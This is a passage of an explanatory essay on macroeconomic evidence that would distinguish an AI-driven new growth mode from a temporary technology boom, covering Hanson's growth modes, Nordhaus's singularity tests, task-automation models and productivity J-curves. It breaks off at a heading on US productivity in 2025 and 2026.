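# Macroeconomic signs that would distinguish a new growth mode from a technology boom

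## Two views of AI and growth, and what would count as evidence between them

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, through the arrival of electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, computers and the internet. Economists disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will change this long-run rate. On one view, AI will cause a technology boom, in which growth speeds up for a while and raises the level of output, then returns to about its earlier rate. On the other, AI will start a new growth mode, a long period in which the economy grows at a roughly steady exponential rate many times higher than before. The two could look much the same in the statistics for some years, so it matters which figures one watches.

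### Measuring growth and its sources

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything a country produces in a year. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for price changes, using a price index called a deflator, so that the quantity produced can be compared between years. Labor productivity is output per hour worked. In the United States it grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and has grown by about 1.6% a year since, according to *Will AI be the next growth engine?* (2025) by ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank.

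An hour of work can yield more because the worker has more equipment, or because people have found better ways of using what they already had. Growth accounting separates these with an identity:

$$g_Y = s_K\,g_K + s_L\,g_L + g_{TFP}$$

Here $g_Y$, $g_K$ and $g_L$ are the growth rates of output, capital and labor, and $s_K$ and $s_L$ are the shares of national income that go to capital and labor. The last term, growth in total factor productivity (TFP), is the output growth that the measured inputs don't explain. The shares serve as weights because competing firms pay for an input roughly what one more unit of it adds to output. The capital share in rich countries has historically been about one third (Trammell and Korinek, 2020, *Economic growth under transformative AI*). At that share, 1% more capital yields about a third of a percent more output.

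If capital grows by 3% in a year, hours worked by 0.6% and output by 2.4%, capital contributes 1.0 percentage point to output growth, labor contributes 0.4, and TFP accounts for the remaining 1.0. Labor productivity rises by 1.8%, with 0.8 points from extra capital per hour and 1.0 from TFP. If a rush to build data centers then doubles capital growth to 6%, output growth rises to 3.4% but TFP growth doesn't change. A surge in GDP can therefore come entirely from spending on machines. TFP is also an imperfect measure because it is a residual, so it includes any errors in measuring output, hours and capital.

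### Growth modes

The idea of a growth mode owes most to the economist Robin Hanson. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) fits curves to estimates of total world output over the past two million years. One version of the model adds the modes together, and the other lets an old mode and a new one interact, so that the transition between them can be sharp or gradual.

| Mode | Doubling time, modes added | Doubling time, modes interacting | Equivalent growth per year |
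|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 0.0003% |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 0.08% |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 4.7% or 11.6% |

These rates include population growth, so they are not comparable with the 2% for income per person. In the interacting version, which Hanson preferred, the industrial transition is so slow that the new mode overtakes the old one only in 2020, and growth should still be climbing toward 11.6% a year, a doubling every 6.3 years, even without AI. That looks doubtful now, because the doubling of world output that ended in 2019 took about 19 years, by the figures in David Roodman's essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Hanson's later writing uses a doubling time of 15 years.

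Within a mode, the growth rate is constant. On Hanson's account, growth accelerates only during the transition to a new mode, when a small, fast-growing part of the economy keeps up its pace until it makes up most of the economy. Suppose a new sector makes up 1% of output and grows by 30% a year while everything else grows by 2%. Total growth is then 2.3%, too small a change to notice. After ten years, the sector is a tenth of the economy and total growth is close to 5%. After nineteen years, it is half the economy and total growth is 16%. Total growth then levels off near 30%. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson dates the industrial acceleration to 1600 to 1900.

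Such takeovers are very rare, because the size of the surrounding economy nearly always limits fast-growing sectors and slows them down. Hanson thinks the next one could come from machinery that can replace almost all human workers. He argues in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on Overcoming Bias, that factories can already double physical capital in weeks or months, but that more capital is of little use without more workers, who take decades to raise and train.

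The earlier jumps multiplied the growth rate by between 60 and 250, and in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* Hanson extrapolates from them to a world economy that doubles in between a week and a month. He has only two transitions to extrapolate from, or a few more if one counts the evolution of animal brains. The older figures are also mostly inferred. Hanson's series has 54 data points, and for most of the span it derives output from guesses about population. One participant in the online debate *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* thought the data so bad that elaborate statistics might add nothing to verbal argument. Roodman reads the same history as growth that has tended to speed up as the economy got bigger, which doesn't require plateaus. Hanson's curves fit better than a single accelerating one (an average error of under 2%, against 10%), but they also have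 more free parameters. The most solid case, the Industrial Revolution, shows that the growth rate of the world economy can rise a great deal and stay up, but we can infer little from it about how large another jump would be.

### AI as one more general-purpose technology

Hanson agrees that most inventions, computers included, leave the growth rate where they found it. The technology-boom view puts AI among them.

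Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, explain the mechanism using the example of the light bulb. As workplaces installed electric light, output per hour rose faster than usual. Once every workplace had it, output per hour stayed higher but went back to growing at its usual rate. A general-purpose technology, such as the electric dynamo, affects growth for longer because it spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. The result is a series of overlapping boosts to growth that can continue for decades, although each boost is temporary.

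In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones adds a reason why even great progress in one technology raises total output so little. Production is a chain of tasks, and the weakest links limit output. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) cites his example of the desktop computer, which has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, though its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited free software would make the country about 2% richer. In another of Jones's illustrative calculations, AI replaces all cognitive labor, which is half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. Spread over twenty years, that adds a little under 0.9 percentage points a year to growth, after which the extra growth stops.

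Baily and colleagues also describe a class of inventions, such as the microscope, that make research itself more efficient and so can raise productivity growth permanently. They conclude that generative AI has the marks of both the dynamo and the microscope. History is a reason for caution, since many earlier general-purpose technologies also automated parts of research without changing the 2% trend. But no earlier instrument could do most of a researcher's job. Jones also calls an acceleration "distinctly possible", though he expects the large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

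### Three paths that output could take

People arguing about AI and growth often confuse three growth paths. The paths are easiest to tell apart on a ratio-scale chart, where steady growth is a straight line and faster steady growth is a steeper one.

On one view, AI raises the level of output once. Growth is above trend while the technology spreads, then returns to trend. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), which turns published forecasts into growth paths, includes a scenario in which AI adds 7% to world output over ten years, or 0.68% a year, before growth returns to its historical 2.07%. An estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu implies only 0.12% a year over the same decade.

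*Growth rises to a higher but steady rate.* The line becomes steeper and then stays straight. In the same paper's version of Korinek and Suh's full-automation scenario, growth climbs from about 2% in 2026 to 18% in 2045 and stays there. Hanson's growth modes also have this shape.

Trammell and Korinek distinguish two ways the growth rate could keep rising. In the mild form it rises without limit as time passes, and in the extreme form output becomes infinite at a finite date. Physics rules out infinite output, as well as endless exponential growth. At most, the economy could follow such a curve for a while, until land, energy or something else limits it.

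An economy whose growth has gone from 2% to 3% to 4% could be on any of these paths. "Explosive growth" describes only speed, usually with a threshold of 20% or 30% a year. An economy's growth rate could pass that threshold and later level off, or it could keep rising. A permanent change can also be small. A lasting rise from 2% to 2.5% would count as a higher steady rate and be valuable over a century, but it would be far smaller than the change brought by the Industrial Revolution.

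### Two regularities that earlier technologies left intact

In 1957 the economist Nicholas Kaldor noted that in industrial economies output per person grows at a roughly constant long-run rate and labor receives a roughly constant share of output. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, call these the Kaldor facts and explain why full automation would end both patterns. At present capital is a poor substitute for labor. There are too few people to work with extra machines, so growth, at about 2% a year, has to come mainly from technology that makes each worker more effective. If machines could do all the work, including building more machines, the supply of workers would no longer limit growth.

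The growth-accounting identity shows how much depends on it. Suppose the labor force is constant and capital grows as fast as output, as it does over long periods. The identity then reduces to

$$g_Y = \frac{g_{TFP}}{1 - s_K}$$

With a capital share of one third, TFP growth of 1% a year supports output growth of 1.5%. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines have replaced labor and the only scarce input is land, which earns 5% of income. Capital earns the other 95%, and the same 1% of TFP growth supports output growth of 20%. Replacing labor with machines causes both the fast growth and the collapse in the labor share, so the two arrive together.

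Neither electricity nor computers produced that combination in the statistics, so there is little reason to expect it from a technology boom. However, growth has to be measured at the frontier, because poorer countries can grow quickly by adopting methods that richer ones already have, as China largely did when it grew by nearly 10% a year for three decades. Trend growth of GDP per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year, according to The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*. The labor share is the less stable of the two regularities. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* reports that the capital share in the United States has been rising slowly for years, so a small further rise would not show that a new growth mode had begun.

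### What makes a sign discriminating

A sign favors one view over another only so far as it is more probable under that view. The measure of this is the likelihood ratio:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{new growth mode})}{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{technology boom})}$$

The odds after seeing a sign should equal the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is near one, the odds should barely change, even if the sign is spectacular.

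Heavy investment in AI is the clearest example of a sign that both views predict. An economy on its way to replacing labor with machines would have to build an enormous number of them, so the new-mode view predicts the spending. The boom view does too, because general-purpose technologies tend to follow a J-curve, which *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (2026) describes as massive investment first, with the gains hidden until later. If the probability of heavy investment were, for illustration, 95% under a new mode and 80% under a boom, the ratio would be about 1.2. Someone who gave the new mode a 10% chance would raise it to just under 12% after seeing the investment.

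Even if a new growth mode is coming, the chance of five straight years of US growth above 10% within some fixed period might be only 20%, because the transition could come later. Under a technology boom, the chance might be one in a thousand. Such growth would then be 200 times as likely under a new mode as under a boom, so after seeing it, someone who had given the new mode a 10% chance should raise that to about 96%.

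If the five years of rapid growth do not occur, that is only weak evidence against a new growth mode. The probability of not seeing them is 80% if AI brings a new mode and 99.9% if it brings a technology boom, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8 and the 10% probability of a new mode falls only to about 8%. Both views expect ordinary growth in the early years of AI. Ordinary growth should count for more as time passes, provided that believers in a new mode have said by when they expect it, because a forecast with no date cannot be shown to be wrong.

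William Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed similar diagnostic tests to track whether the evidence favors stagnation, steady growth or acceleration. The likelihood ratios for several signs can be multiplied together only if the signs are independent under each view. Optimism about AI, for example, could raise both investment and interest rates, so counting both in full would count the optimism twice.

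## The growth model behind the proposed tests, and Nordhaus's results

Nordhaus derived his diagnostic tests from a small growth model, so their reliability depends on the model's. He first circulated the paper in 2015, revised it in 2017, and published the final version in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021. It starts from the observation that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, yet growth in the economy as a whole did not pick up. Making things takes labor, energy and materials as well as information, so the effect of cheaper computing on total output depends on how far computing can replace those other inputs.

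### Output from labor and information capital

The model has two inputs. One is information capital, meaning computers, software and similar equipment. The other is labor, with which Nordhaus lumps everything else. Output and investment follow

$$Y = F(AK, L), \qquad \frac{dK}{dt} = sY - \delta K$$

Here $K$ is the quantity of information capital and $A$ is the amount of work each unit does. Technical progress raises $A$ at a constant rate $h$, and nobody in the model does research. The labor force $L$ grows at rate $n$, people save a fixed fraction $s$ of output, and a fraction $\delta$ of the capital wears out each year.

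The growth-accounting identity then becomes

$$g_Y = s_K\,(h + g_K) + (1 - s_K)\,n$$

where $s_K$ is capital's share of income. If that share rises, fast-improving capital counts for more in total growth and slow-growing labor counts for less.

Whether it rises depends on the elasticity of substitution. Suppose machines become 1% cheaper to use relative to workers. With an elasticity of 1.25, firms raise the ratio of machines to workers by 1.25%, so the share of their spending that goes to machines rises. With an elasticity of 0.8, they raise the ratio by only 0.8%, so that share falls. Economists call two inputs gross substitutes if the elasticity is above one and gross complements if it is below one.

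When the elasticity is below one, there are soon too few workers and materials to make use of extra information capital. Capital's share of income shrinks toward zero, output growth falls to $n$, and output per person stops growing no matter how fast computers improve. The model predicts less growth than the historical record shows because it leaves out progress that makes workers more effective.

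At an elasticity of exactly one, capital's share is fixed and growth settles at a constant rate:

$$g_Y = n + \frac{s_K}{1 - s_K}\,h$$

With a capital share of one third and progress of 10% a year, output per person grows by 5% a year. Reinvestment helps, but each round adds less than the last. An extra 1% of capital raises output by a third of a percent. Reinvesting that gain raises capital by a third of a percent, which raises output by another ninth of a percent, and so on.

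Above one, capital's share climbs toward 100%. Labor eventually matters so little that 1% more capital yields 1% more output, and the rounds of reinvestment stop shrinking. Growth is then

$$g_Y = h + s\,\frac{Y}{K} - \delta$$

and $Y/K$, the output from each unit of capital, itself grows at rate $h$. Suppose that progress is 10% a year, that people save 20% of output, that 5% of capital wears out each year and that a unit of capital yields half a unit of output. Output grows by 15% a year. Seven years later a unit of capital yields twice as much, and output grows by 25% a year. After seven more years the figure is 45%. Growth keeps rising although the rate of technical progress is the same throughout.

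In his main simulation, Nordhaus holds labor constant and sets progress at 10% a year and the elasticity at 1.25. Growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years, or much later if progress is slower. Wages accelerate too, and by year 80 they are growing by 200% a year. Workers' share of output shrinks toward zero, but output grows so fast that their wages still rise.

The wage result depends on machines being imperfect substitutes for workers, so that adding machines still makes each worker slightly more productive. If machines were perfect substitutes, wages would stagnate. Nordhaus also considers a case where machines perfectly replace only unskilled workers. Unskilled wages then fall with the price of machines, while skilled wages grow rapidly.

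Cheap computing might also raise growth by changing what people buy. If consumers moved their spending toward goods with falling prices, the fastest-improving industries would eventually dominate the economy. Nordhaus checked this against US data on 89 categories of consumption from 1929 to 2012. On balance, the categories with the fastest price declines lost a little spending share, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year, although information-technology products as a group gained share. Even a strong shift in spending could raise total growth only to the rate of the fastest-growing industry, so in his framework growth can rise without limit only through production.

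### Six tests on US data

An elasticity above one has several consequences that economists can look for in national statistics. Most of the data Nordhaus used for the draft end between 2012 and 2015.

| Test | What the US data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above one | Close to one | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
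| Rising capital share of income | Up by about 0.2 points a year since 1990 and nearly 0.5 since 2000 | Positive |
| Accelerating rise in the capital-output ratio | A slow fall since 1960, nearly flat at the end | Negative |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Up, mostly because of intellectual property products | Positive |
| Productivity growth hidden by poor measurement | No broad speed-up of TFP outside the information-technology industries | Negative |

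The elasticity test concerns the condition that the rest of the model depends on, and it is the hardest to interpret. Nordhaus could not reliably distinguish the elasticity between capital and labor from one. Robin Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model* takes the best estimates to be below one, and Trammell and Korinek cite a 2022 review for the view that it is no higher than one. However, the model is about information capital, and Nordhaus's estimates of the elasticity between information capital and other inputs were above one. These estimates are more relevant to the model than the one in the table, and more favorable to acceleration, although his most recent evidence suggested that the elasticity might have fallen below one for equipment since 2000.

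Productivity growth should rise because the model's TFP growth is $s_K h$, the rate of technical progress weighted by capital's share. Nordhaus regards this as the central prediction but a poor way to tell theories apart, since many other things can raise productivity growth. The capital share passed its test, though housing and measurement problems may explain much of the rise.

Nordhaus argues that the capital-output ratio should rise because quality-adjusted capital accumulates faster than output, although other economists dispute even the direction of this effect. Information capital did increase relative to output, but it was too small a part of total capital to move the overall ratio. Information capital's share of total capital should approach 100% as the fastest-improving kind of capital crowds out the rest. That share was rising, but computers and other information-processing equipment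 had recently become a smaller part of information capital.

The last test addresses an objection from Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, who argued that official statistics were missing an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley. If the statistics understated how fast computers and software were improving, measured TFP growth would speed up in the industries that buy them, because those industries would seem to get more output from the same inputs. Through 2014, there was no broad speedup in these industries.

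*Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes the published version and includes two further predictions, that capital goods should become very cheap and that wage growth should accelerate. Neither prediction held, because the cost of capital outside computers was falling fairly slowly and wage growth was slowing. The published version is more guarded than the draft. Its introduction, which a finance blog reposted as *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), calls the finding that the singularity is not near a "tentative conclusion" and presents the tests as a source of early warning. Trammell and Korinek report that extending the analysis to 2025 does not change the conclusions.

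### Why the extrapolation gave a century

Nordhaus defined the singularity as the point at which growth passes 20% a year. In his simulation, capital's share of income passes 80% at about the same time. The actual share was around 40% and, in the regression he used, was rising by 0.47 percentage points a year. At that rate it would take about 85 years to reach 80%, which gives a date of 2100, plus or minus 20 years depending on the period used to fit the trend. The same calculation for information capital's share of the capital stock gave a wait of more than a century.

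A straight-line projection of the capital share overestimates how long the rise will take, because in the model the share climbs faster as capital grows faster. Using Nordhaus's progress rate and elasticity, and starting with a capital share of 40%, capital growth of 3% a year and depreciation of 5%, the share at first rises by 0.6 points a year. At that pace it would reach 80% in 64 years, but in the model it does so in about 47. The straight line therefore overestimates the time by about a third, which matters but doesn't change the order of magnitude.

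The extrapolation also applies the 80% threshold to the wrong quantities. In the model, $s_K$ is the income share of information capital alone, because everything else counts as labor. Nordhaus compared the threshold with the income share of all capital, including buildings and housing, and then with information capital's share of the capital stock. Information capital's own share of income is surely far below 40%. US spending on information-processing equipment was less than 2% of GDP in 2024, by Trammell and Korinek's figures. An input with 2% of income that improves by 10% a year adds only 0.2 percentage points to growth, so the early part of the curve could last a very long time with little visible effect on growth.

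A more serious problem is that the extrapolation holds the elasticity of substitution fixed, while the argument for a new growth mode is that AI will change it. Trammell and Korinek give a simple example in which firms can build a robot that does a worker's job, but only at a high fixed cost. As long as wages are low, nobody builds any, and capital consists of ordinary equipment that complements workers. Once wages rise far enough, robots become worth building, and from then on capital and labor are perfect substitutes at the margin. Data from before the switch would show a steady labor share and an elasticity no higher than one. Even a century of such data would be of little use for estimating how far off the switch was.

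Nordhaus's model also leaves out research. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, distinguishes two feedback loops. In the first, which Nordhaus designed his tests to detect, more capital yields more output, which pays for more capital. In the second, new ideas raise output, the extra output pays for more AI systems, and those systems produce more ideas. The second loop cannot occur in Nordhaus's model because the model assumes that technology improves at a constant rate, whatever happens in the economy. Some forecasters expect automated research to set off the acceleration. Trammell and Korinek note that this hypothesis implies a nearly discontinuous change, with very little advance warning in ordinary economic data. They leave open whether automating research alone would produce explosive growth.

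The negative results are therefore decent evidence that an acceleration of the kind Nordhaus modeled had not begun by about 2014, since in his simulation the capital share and the growth rate rise for decades before growth reaches 20%. They are much weaker evidence about an acceleration that starts in research laboratories. A participant in the *Are we approaching the singularity?* discussion doubted the model's assumptions of a very high share of information capital and slow growth of other capital, but thought the conclusion would hold. They also objected that the method combines a small amount of short-term data with strong assumptions about the form technological change would take. In *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson commented that the model is far from the only possible one. He praised it for setting a good standard, and asked whether anyone could find an equally simple and concrete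 model that fits the data better.

### Automating one task after another

The main alternative describes production as a long list of tasks. In the model of Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a worker does each task until someone automates it, after which a machine can do it instead. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, so output depends heavily on whichever tasks are going worst. If a fraction $\beta$ of the tasks is automated, and other technical progress is left aside, output is

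$$Y = \left[\beta\left(\frac{K}{\beta}\right)^{\rho} + (1-\beta)\left(\frac{L}{1-\beta}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma} < 0$$

where $\sigma$ is the elasticity. The two fractions inside the brackets are the capital on each automated task and the labor on each remaining one.

In this model, automation works like an improvement in labor, and it makes capital less effective. Suppose 100 workers cover 50 tasks, two to a task. If machines take over 25 of those tasks, each remaining task gets four workers. That adds a lot to output because those tasks were holding it back, while the machines are spread a little more thinly.

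Automating more tasks raises capital's share of income. But as capital accumulates, the output of the automated tasks gets cheaper, and because demand for it is inelastic, spending on it falls, which lowers capital's share. Depending on the pace of automation, the share can rise, fall or stay constant.

Aghion and colleagues consider a case where firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. With an elasticity of one half, automating 1% of them a year produces long-run growth of 2% a year. In their example, capital's share of income rises from zero and levels off at around one third. Machines eventually do almost every task, but workers still earn about two thirds of income because the few tasks left to them are indispensable and expensive. The model can therefore reproduce steady growth and a stable labor share through two centuries of automation, which Nordhaus's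 model with an elasticity above one cannot.

It also shows that the elasticity test might give little warning. Capital and labor remain complements as long as some tasks need people, even if those tasks are 1% of the total. If machines take over the last of them, capital and labor become perfect substitutes and growth takes off much as in Nordhaus's accelerating case. Trammell and Korinek describe a result by Korinek and Donghyun Suh that the same thing happens even without full automation if automation permanently outpaces capital accumulation, so that there are never enough machines to do all the tasks they could do.

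Productivity growth is still a valid test in this model, since faster automation means faster growth. Looking for hidden productivity growth is also still valid, since it only checks the measurements. The capital share is a weaker test, because it can stay near one third until automation is almost complete, and a burst of automation that later slows down could raise it without a new growth mode. Wage growth becomes misleading. In Korinek and Suh's calibration, wages rise, then fall, and finally stagnate at a low level, so a period of high wages could come just before the change. The model makes no prediction about the share of information capital, because it has only one kind of capital.

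### Runaway growth without gross substitutes

In that model, the economist chooses the pace of automation. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) makes the pace depend on the economy itself. Every task generates data as a by-product, such as recordings of how people drive or draft contracts, and AI systems trained on the data get better at the task, with diminishing returns. Capital and labor are perfect substitutes within each task, so firms use whichever is cheaper, but the tasks themselves can be strong complements.

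If the stock of capital is fixed, this loop is slow. The fraction of tasks that people perform declines only as a power of time, with a long tail of work that machines could do but people still do more cheaply. Automation can spread even more slowly if a data-rich core such as software benefits mostly from its own data. The core then becomes so productive that it draws capital away from everything else, and stronger feedback within it can delay automation in the rest of the economy.

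The result changes when households can save and build more capital. Farboodi and colleagues prove that there is then a path on which the economy becomes fully automated and output grows without bound by some finite date. They sketch the reasoning with an economy in which output is $Y = AK$ and people save a constant fraction $s$ of it. Growth is at least

$$g_Y \ge sA - \delta$$

and $A$ rises with the accumulated data, which in turn come from output, so that $A$ behaves like $Y^{\omega}$ for some positive $\omega$. Even a small $\omega$ is enough. If $\omega$ is 0.5 and we ignore depreciation, each doubling of output takes about 71% as long as the one before. A first doubling of 20 years leads to a second of 14 and a third of 10, and infinitely many doublings fit into 68 years. Neither loop can do this alone, because data run into diminishing returns and capital wears out.

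None of this requires an elasticity above one. At any given level of automation, capital and labor may be complements, in which case an economist would measure an elasticity below one. But machines keep taking over tasks, and once they have taken over enough, the perfect substitution within tasks outweighs the complementarity between them. A measured elasticity below one therefore does not offer the reassurance it did in Nordhaus's model.

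It is hard to say how much weight to give this theorem. It can describe a real economy only until physical limits take hold. The proof treats all tasks as alike, which Farboodi and colleagues consider harmless for the growth result. The model also keeps the list of tasks fixed. If new tasks kept appearing faster than AI systems could gather data on them, people would retain an advantage in the newest ones. The proof also establishes only that a finite date exists, not whether it is 15 or 300 years away.

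If the mechanism is right, the wage test would miss the new growth mode, because long-run wages stagnate while output grows explosively. The capital-output ratio would fall as each unit of capital yields more and more output, but Nordhaus counted a fall as a negative result. The capital share would still work as a sign, because labor's share goes to zero when wages stagnate and output grows explosively.

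Trammell and Korinek describe an exception even to that. In their example, machines can build more machines without people, but producing consumer goods still requires both, with an elasticity of substitution of exactly one. The stock of machines and the supply of consumer goods both grow rapidly, while labor's share of the consumer sector stays constant. They set the case aside because it depends on the elasticity being exactly one. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which now maintains a monthly tracker based on Nordhaus's tests, has dropped the elasticity and the capital-output ratio and kept productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital. Of these, only productivity growth rises in every version of the acceleration described here, and it clearly rises only after the acceleration has begun.

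## Accelerating growth versus a temporary rise in growth

Productivity growth rises both in a technology boom and in a transition to a new growth mode, so a high growth rate alone does little to tell them apart. The change in the rate is more useful, because in a transition growth keeps accelerating long after it would have peaked in a boom.

### Two growth paths compared

Suppose that output would grow by 2% a year without AI, and that AI causes a boom that eventually makes output 20% higher than it would have been. New technologies usually spread along an S-curve: slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last users adopt them. If $S(t)$ is the fraction of the gain that has arrived by year $t$, and the curve is the standard logistic one, then

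$$\text{extra growth} = \ln(1.2)\; k\; S(t)\,[1 - S(t)]$$

where $k$ sets the speed. If the middle 80% of the gain takes 11 years, $k$ is 0.4. The extra growth is largest at the midpoint, when half the gain has arrived, and it then equals 0.182 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 1.8 percentage points. Total growth therefore peaks at 3.8% and sinks back to 2%.

In a second economy, the growth rate starts at 2% and doubles every five years. It rises at about the same pace in the second decade of the earlier example, in which a sector growing by 30% a year takes over the economy. With the boom's midpoint at year 7, as in the table, the two paths are close in the early years.

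| Year | Growth, boom | Growth, doubling every 5 years | Output, boom | Output, doubling every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 2.0% | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 2.8% | 2.6% | 105 | 105 |
| 4 | 3.3% | 3.5% | 112 | 111 |
| 5 | 3.6% | 4.0% | 116 | 116 |
| 6 | 3.8% | 4.6% | 120 | 121 |
| 7 | 3.8% | 5.3% | 125 | 127 |
| 8 | 3.8% | 6.1% | 130 | 134 |
| 10 | 3.3% | 8.0% | 139 | 154 |
| 15 | 2.3% | 16.0% | 159 | 275 |

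The boom is slightly ahead at first, but the two growth rates stay within half a percentage point of each other for the first five years, after which the economies are the same size. The gap in growth rates reaches one point a little after year 6 and two points before year 8. By year 10, the boom economy is growing by 3.3% a year and slowing, while the accelerating economy is growing by 8%.

The change in the growth rate gives a slightly earlier signal. Between years 2 and 4, growth rises by 0.5 percentage points in the boom and 0.8 in the accelerating economy. Between years 4 and 6, it rises by a little under 0.5 points in the boom and 1.1 in the accelerating economy. Between years 6 and 8, it is unchanged in the boom and rises by 1.5 points in the accelerating economy. In principle, one could see the boom losing momentum about three years before its midpoint, but ordinary fluctuations are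 larger than these differences. A later section calculates how long detection would take.

A permanent rise to steady 3.8% growth is harder to distinguish from the boom than accelerating growth is, because it looks the same as the boom until the boom fades. The boom's extra growth doesn't fall to half its peak until year 11 or 12, more than four years after the midpoint.

### How large earlier booms were

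Electrification and computers and the internet give a sense of how general-purpose technologies have affected US productivity growth. Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) gives the long-run rates for electrification. For computers and the internet, *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2017), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, gives the rates during and after the boom. The rate before the boom comes from *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by the economist Philip Luck for CSIS, a Washington think tank.

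| Episode | Labor productivity growth before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrification and other inventions of its time | 1.8% (1870–1920) | 2.8% (1920–1970) | 1.6% (1970–2014) |
| Computers and the internet | 1.5% (1987–1995) | 2.8% (1995–2004) | 1.3% (2005–2016) |

The computer boom added about 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour for nine years, raising the level by about 12%, and then ended. Economists took several years to recognize it. The boom in the worked example is similarly strong, adding an average of 1.3 points a year over its middle 11 years.

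The effect of electrification is harder to isolate, because Gordon's fifty years of fast growth also include the car, modern chemicals and a great expansion of schooling, but the timing fits. Factories in the steam age drove all their machines from one engine through shafts and belts, and the first owners to electrify just replaced the engine with a large motor. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) describes how the big gains came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their plants around small motors on each machine. An extra percentage point of growth a year for fifty years leaves output per hour more than 60% higher than it would otherwise have been. Someone living through the middle of that period could easily have taken the faster growth for a permanent change.

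In both episodes, growth averaged no more than 2.8%, and the rise was no more than 1.3 points. Growth is higher in a boom's best years than on average; in the example, the rise averages 1.3 points and peaks at 1.8. Adding 1.8 to a trend of 1.5% gives 3.3%. A reasonable ceiling for a boom is therefore about 3.5% a year for labor productivity, sustained over a decade, or about 4% for total output if hours worked keep growing as slowly as they do now. Single years above the ceiling are weak evidence of a new growth mode, because productivity often jumps when an economy comes out of a recession.

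Growth above the ceiling would be unprecedented for a boom, but that would not prove that a new growth mode had begun. For any S-curve boom that raises output by a fraction $G$ and delivers the middle 80% of the gain in $T$ years,

$$\text{peak extra growth} = \frac{\ln 3 \times \ln(1+G)}{T}$$

If the same 20% gain came twice as fast, it would add 3.6 percentage points at the peak and raise output growth to 5.6%. AI could spread faster than electric motors did, since many firms can use it without rebuilding anything. But a faster boom would also end sooner, so how long growth stays above the ceiling matters as much as how high it gets. In the table's accelerating economy, the ten-year average of output growth doesn't pass 4% until the tenth year, when the current rate is already above 7%.

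### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics can also make an ordinary boom look like an acceleration, as *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains. To get much out of a general-purpose technology, a firm has to retrain its staff, redesign its processes and often change what it sells. This work is an investment because it takes effort now and brings benefits later. But national accounts treat most of it as a running cost and don't count the new processes as output. While the firm is reorganizing, it seems to produce less with the same number of people, so measured productivity is too low.

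Later the error reverses. The new processes raise the output of ordinary goods, which the accounts count, but the accounts still leave the processes out of the firm's capital. No measured input explains the extra output, so it shows up in measured TFP. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises, in the shape of a J.

Suppose output per hour would otherwise grow by 1.5% a year. Over four years, firms gradually move 2% of their work from serving customers to reorganization, keep it there for four years, and then move it back over another four. Each unit of output given up for reorganization raises annual output by 0.15 units from then on. Measured growth in output per hour averages about 1.2% in the first four years, 1.8% in the next four and 2.2% in the last four, then returns to 1.5%. Growth appears to accelerate steadily for twelve years, but the reorganization has only made output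 2.4% higher than it would otherwise have been.

The size of the hidden investment limits how much a J-curve can raise measured growth. To add two percentage points a year for four years just by moving people back to ordinary work, firms would have to shift 8% of all their labor out of reorganization. A J-curve can therefore resemble the first few years of an acceleration, but it could hardly produce a growth rate of 8% or 16%.

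The hidden investment in computing was still large. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors estimated it from stock prices. If a dollar of software goes with several dollars of market value, the firm presumably owns something valuable that its accounts omit. After they added the hidden investment that goes with computer hardware and software, the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 was about 16% higher than the official figure. Applying this method to AI now would be risky, because investors' optimism about future profits would look the same in stock prices as reorganization already done.

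Because of the J-curve, poor early productivity figures are only weak evidence against AI, and a moderate rise later is only weak evidence for a new growth mode. People can also use the J-curve to excuse any disappointing number. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, said in February 2026 that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data" and that there might or might not be a J-curve, according to *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*.

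### US productivity in 2025 and 2026

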